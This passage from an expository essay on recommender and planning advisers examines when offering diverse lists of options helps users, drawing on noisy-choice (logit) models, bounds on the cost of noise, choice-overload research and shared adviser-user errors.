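Diversity also makes it possible to learn how the scores depend on the past. To find out what someone would want after a given history, the adviser has to give her that history, and her history changes more slowly the longer she has used the platform. Raising one item's share of her history by 50 percentage points multiplies the total number of rounds by at least 1.5. Twenty such moves multiply the total by more than 3,000, and 40 moves multiply it by more than 11 million.

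The method avoids this by keeping the person's history close to an even mix while it learns, since it can always reach such mixes. Small changes around that mix are enough to learn the scores if they follow a regular enough formula, such as a polynomial of limited degree. The method then uses the formula to extrapolate to histories it has never observed. Assuming that such a formula holds is a strong assumption. It excludes preferences that change abruptly once someone has seen enough of something, and an adviser that has only observed varied histories would have no warning of such a change.

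## What if people do not pick the best option offered?

The set values so far assume that the decision-maker finds the option that is best for her. In practice she may be in a hurry, misread a plan or judge a film by its poster. Viappiani and Boutilier consider several models of such errors. The most common is the *logit rule*, which gives the probability that she picks option a from the list S as

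$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\gamma V(a)}}{\sum_{b\in S}e^{\gamma V(b)}}.$$

The parameter γ measures how precisely she chooses, and 1/γ is the size of the noise in units of utility. She picks the better of two options 73% of the time if their utilities differ by 1/γ, and more than 99% of the time if they differ by 5/γ.

Suppose γ = 1. If the adviser offers someone only an option worth 1, she gets 1. If it adds an option worth 0, she picks the better one 73% of the time and gets 0.73 on average. The second option lowers her average, though it would make no difference to someone who always picks the best option.

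Adding a moderately bad option does the most harm. An added option that is worse by z lowers the value she gets by z/(1 + e^{γz}) on average. With γ = 1, the loss is 0.05 for an option that is worse by 0.1, because choosing it hardly matters, and 0.03 for one that is worse by 5, because she almost never chooses it. The loss is largest, at 0.28, when the option is worse by 1.28.

The danger is different in Viappiani and Boutilier's simpler model, where errors are slips and the user has the same small chance of picking each inferior option. If that chance is 10%, an option that is 5 worse than the best one lowers her expected utility by 0.5.

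### Mistakes or hidden tastes?

The logit rule also describes someone who makes no mistakes. If each option's utility includes a random term drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a person who always picks the option with the highest total utility chooses with exactly the same probabilities. Adding the option worth 0 raises the set value by log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31 if the random terms are real tastes, but lowers it by 0.27 if they are errors.

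The adviser therefore can't tell from a single choice per person whether variety helps. The earlier method estimated σ, the strength of hidden tastes, from how often people choose an option with lower measured quality. If they do so 30% of the time when the gap is one point, σ is about 1.35 points, but only if every such choice reflects a taste. If all of them were slips, σ would be zero and a diverse list would serve tastes that don't exist. Showing people the same pair twice helps to distinguish tastes from slips, because people with a stable taste choose the same option again, while people who slipped often don't.

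### When does a second option still pay?

Suppose the adviser has one option and can add another whose measured quality is lower by q. The hidden parts are normal with standard deviation σ and correlation r. For someone who follows the logit rule, the second option raises the set value exactly when

$$q<\gamma\sigma^2(1-r).$$

To see why, let z be the amount by which the second option is really better for her than the first. Then z is normally distributed with mean −q and variance 2σ²(1 − r).

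1. Compare a case where the second option is better by z with one where it is worse by z. The first case is less likely, by a factor of exp(−qz/(σ²(1 − r))).
2. She is more likely to pick the second option when it is better, by a factor of exp(γz).
3. At q = γσ²(1 − r), the two factors cancel for every z, so gains and losses balance exactly. With a smaller q, the gains are larger.

If the options have equal measured quality, adding the second one never does harm under this rule, however noisy her choices are. Noise does limit how much quality the adviser can give up for variety. Doubling σ quadruples this limit. The limit for a near-copy with a correlation of 0.9 is a tenth of the limit for an unrelated option.

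The table uses the earlier example in which the first house has a measured quality of 10. Each entry is the exact set value with γ = 1, so the noise is one point.

| Second house | Perfect chooser, σ = 0.5 | Noisy chooser, σ = 0.5 | Perfect chooser, σ = 1 | Noisy chooser, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Near-copy, quality 10 | 10.09 | 10.01 | 10.18 | 10.05 |
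| Unrelated, quality 9.5 | 10.10 | 9.91 | 10.35 | 10.15 |
| Opposed, quality 8.8 | 10.06 | 9.84 | 10.34 | 10.15 |

At σ = 0.5, the unrelated house is the best second house for a perfect chooser, but it makes a noisy chooser worse off than having no second house. This is because its quality is lower by 0.5, which exceeds the limit of 0.25. At σ = 1, the limit rises to 1, so the house is worth including again.

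Noise also changes how far apart options should be. In the earlier example with two plans on either side of a flat peak, some spread was worthwhile however weak the hidden tastes were. With noisy choice and smooth tastes, spread is worthwhile only if γσ² is above 1, because she can't reliably tell apart plans that differ slightly. With rough tastes and σ = γ = 1, noise reduces the best distance from the peak only from 0.26 to about 0.23, but it reduces the net gain from 0.29 to 0.11.

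If γ is zero, the user picks at random, so the set value is the average measured quality of the list. The best list then contains the options with the highest measured quality. Viappiani and Boutilier observe that anyone who ranks options individually and shows the top few implicitly assumes that the user picks at random.

### How much can noise cost?

Viappiani and Boutilier prove that noisy choice under the logit rule never lowers the value of a list of m options by more than

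$$\frac1\gamma\,W\!\Big(\frac{m-1}{e}\Big),$$

where W(y) is the number x that solves xeˣ = y. The loss reaches this bound when one option is the best and all the others are worse by the same amount, which is 1/γ more than the bound itself. The table compares the bound with what a perfect chooser gains from m unrelated options of equal measured quality.

| Options, m | Gain for a perfect chooser (σ = 1) | Largest possible loss from noise (γ = 1) |
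|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.63 |

The bound also limits the loss from showing a noisy chooser a list designed for a perfect one. Noise lowers the value of the best list for a perfect chooser by at most the bound, and no list is worth more to a noisy chooser than that list is worth to a perfect one. So, for a noisy chooser, the value of that list is within the bound of the best possible.

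In their example with five products, utilities run from 0 to 1. Under a uniform prior, the best single product is P2, worth 0.550, and the best pair for a perfect chooser is P1 and P4, worth 0.674. With mild noise (γ = 10), P1 and P4 are still the best pair, at 0.662. With γ = 1, which is a lot of noise on this scale, they are worth only 0.544, and the best pair is P1 and P2, at 0.555. The other nine pairs are all worse than P2 alone. The pair designed for perfect choosers is worth only 0.011 less than the best pair, which supports the claim by Viappiani and Boutilier that such lists work well for noisy users too. But with this much noise, offering even the best pair instead of P2 alone gains only 0.005.

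Noise also makes returns diminish faster as the list grows. For a perfect chooser, the gain from unrelated options of equal measured quality grows slowly but without limit. Under the logit rule, it never exceeds γσ². In a very long list, the rule multiplies the normal density of the hidden part x by e^{γx}, which raises the average hidden part of her pick from 0 to γσ². Adding options to such a list leaves the proportions of outstanding and ordinary ones unchanged, so she is no more likely to pick an outstanding one. With σ = 1 and γ = 1, she gains 0.36 from two options and would gain only 1 from an endless list.

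### Filling a fixed number of places

A website may have to show exactly three items, even if fewer are worth showing. Bengs and Hüllermeier calculate the best such lists when the adviser knows every option's score and users pick options with probability proportional to their scores. In one example, the five scores are 1, 0.122, 0.044, 0.037 and 0.017. If the list contains the three best options, the option users pick has an average score of 0.87. If it contains the best option and the two worst, the average rises to 0.95, because users then pick the best option more often.

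This doesn't always favour weak options. With scores of 1, 0.681, 0.572, 0.543 and 0.399, the best list of three is the top three options, because someone who picks the second or third loses little. If the lowest score falls to 0.171, that option replaces the third best. In general, the best list combines some of the best options with some of the worst and always includes the top one.

Bengs and Hüllermeier compare the weak options to *decoys*, which in psychology are inferior options that make a similar, better option more attractive. In their simpler model, though, a weak option doesn't change the relative chances of any two other options, so removing it would make the best option even more likely to be picked. If everyone has the same tastes, as this model assumes, an adviser that can shorten the list should do so rather than fill it with bad options.

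### Does a long list put people off?

The logit rule assumes that people always pick something and enjoy it as much as they would if it were the only option. Research on *choice overload* has questioned both assumptions. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes the experiments by Iyengar and Lepper (2000) that revived interest in the subject.

In one experiment, shoppers at an upscale grocery store passed a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. The larger display attracted more people, but 3% of those who saw it bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who saw the smaller one. In another experiment, participants chose from 6 or 30 exotic chocolates. Those with 30 found choosing more enjoyable but also more difficult and frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those with 6, and 12% of them accepted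 a box of chocolates instead of money, compared with 48% of those with 6.

Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 63 results from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. On average, a larger assortment had virtually no effect, but results varied considerably between experiments. Attempts to repeat the jam study in a German supermarket and the chocolate study in a laboratory had found no overload. Scheibehenne and colleagues identified some conditions that seem necessary for overload, such as having no clear prior preference and no obviously superior option, but none that reliably produces it.

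*Choice Overload*, a later meta-analysis by Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) of 99 results from 7,202 people, found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the task is difficult, people are unsure of their preferences, or they want to spend little effort. Once it took these conditions into account, the overall effect was significant. This differs from the earlier finding but is compatible with it, since an effect that depends on circumstances can average to zero across a mixed collection of experiments.

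These conditions often hold for an adviser's clients. A police chief comparing maps of patrol zones faces complicated options and may not know in advance what matters to her. But the experiments offer little evidence on whether she should see three maps or five. In the first meta-analysis, the small assortments averaged seven options and the large ones 34, so even the small ones were longer than many of the lists considered here. The results do suggest, as diminishing returns already do, that an adviser needs a good reason to offer dozens of complex options.

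Variety may make choosing easier. As an assortment grows, its best options tend to become more similar, and Scheibehenne and colleagues list this among the proposed causes of overload. Under the logit rule, too, people make mistakes most often between options of nearly equal value. In *Understanding the Role of Latent Feature Diversification on Choice Difficulty and Satisfaction*, Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg (2016) varied the diversity of a film recommender's lists while controlling for their overall predicted quality. Users found the diverse lists more attractive and easier to choose from. Small diverse lists were as satisfying as standard lists of the top-ranked films and took less effort to choose from. This supports offering a few distinct options, at least for films, although the study measured how users felt rather than whether they found the best film.

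### Rejecting or changing a proposal

Li and Zhu assume that the decision-maker always adopts something from the list. They acknowledge that she may instead adopt only part of a proposal and make her own changes, but leave this to future work. If she rejects every option, the existing theory applies more easily, because her fallback acts as an extra option.

This changes the advice for an adviser who may propose only one option. A client with nothing to fall back on should get the option with the highest measured quality. But a client who already lives in a house of quality 10 and can stay there will be choosing between two houses. By the earlier calculations for a perfect chooser with σ = 2, adding a near-copy of equal quality gives a set value of 10.36, while adding an opposed house of quality 8.8 gives 11.07. The adviser should therefore propose the opposed house, even though it has the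 lowest measured quality of the three, because the client can turn it down if she dislikes it.

People may also be reluctant to leave what they have. Suppose she moves only if the new house is at least one point better for her, σ is 1 and both houses have equal measured quality. The gain from offering an unrelated house falls by 22%, from 0.56 to 0.44. The gain from offering a near-copy falls by 92%, from 0.18 to 0.01, because a near-copy is rarely a whole point better. An adviser who expects such reluctance should propose options that differ clearly from what the person already has.

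If people can adjust the options they are offered, each option also covers those near it, so fewer are needed and near-copies lose most of their value. In the quarter-circle example, it took three options to keep everyone's loss below 3.5%. If people can move any option by up to 7.5° without penalty, two are enough.

She may also combine parts of different proposals. Suppose a bus plan has a northern and a southern half, and the hidden part of its value is the sum of two unrelated, equally important parts, one for each half. Two plans that differ in both halves are worth 0.56σ more than one plan if she must choose one whole. If she can take the north from one and the south from the other, they are worth 0.80σ more than one plan, as much as two perfectly opposed plans. The adviser should then make the plans differ in every part she can swap.

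This works only if the parts are compatible. In Atlanta, moving a beat from one zone to another changes the workload of both zones and may disconnect one of them. A proposal that barely satisfies the model's constraints leaves little room for such changes, so a slightly less efficient plan with more slack can be a better starting point.

### When the adviser and the decision-maker make the same mistakes

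A list is useful because the decision-maker knows something that the adviser doesn't. Suppose all the options have equal measured quality and unrelated, normally distributed hidden parts, and she picks the one that seems best to her. Let c be the correlation, across the options on the list, between how good they seem to her and how good they really are. If her judgements are also normal, she gains

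$$c\,\sigma E_m,$$

where E_m is again the expected maximum of m independent standard normal variables. At c = 0.5 she gets half the gain of a perfect chooser. At c = 0 the list is worth no more than a single option. If c is negative, a longer list makes her worse off. At c = −0.2, two options cost her 0.11σ and ten cost her 0.31σ, because more options give her more chances to pick something she badly overestimates.

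The benefit of offering a list depends on how well the official judges options that the adviser already considers equally good. Suppose measured quality and the hidden part vary equally across all possible plans. One official judges plans by measured quality alone. Her judgements have a correlation of 0.71 with the plans' true value, but they can't help her choose between plans of equal measured quality. A second official perceives only the hidden part, with errors that have three times its variance. Her correlation is 0.35 across all plans but 0.5 on the list, so five unrelated plans gain her 0.58σ. The adviser benefits more from the second official, although she is less accurate overall, because her information is new to the adviser.

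Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2024) study a similar problem in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* An algorithm picks a shortlist from n items and a person chooses one of them, but both rank the items with errors. They ask which shortlist length maximises the chance that the person picks the best item. In their main model, if the errors are independent, some length between 2 and n − 1 does better than either the algorithm or the person alone, even when the two are equally accurate. The pair does worse if the person anchors on the algorithm's ranking, using it as the starting point for her own.

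Advisers can cause such a dependence themselves. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) cites a field experiment on a film recommendation site in which recommendations changed what users believed about films they hadn't seen. Those beliefs predicted which films they later watched. If an adviser overrates a film and its recommendation persuades the user to overrate it too, she can no longer correct the mistake by choosing something else.

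Aridor and colleagues collected data that could help to detect this. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the site asked users to predict how they would rate films they hadn't seen, including some it might later recommend, and to say how sure they were. An adviser with such data could compare users' beliefs before and after a recommendation. The adviser could also distinguish films that users avoid because they expect to dislike them from films they know too little about, which may only need a better description.

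The right response to a bias depends on whether it is a mistake. Li and Zhu note that their model may fail if the decision-maker has a consistent, unknown bias for or against some region of the options. If a police chief dislikes plans that move the northern boundary because they would cause real problems, the adviser should lower those plans' measured quality. If she dislikes them only because they are unfamiliar, lowering their measured quality would build her mistake into the list. The adviser could instead keep one such plan on the list and explain its consequences, or show the plans in random order without marking a favourite, so that her judgement stays as independent as possible.
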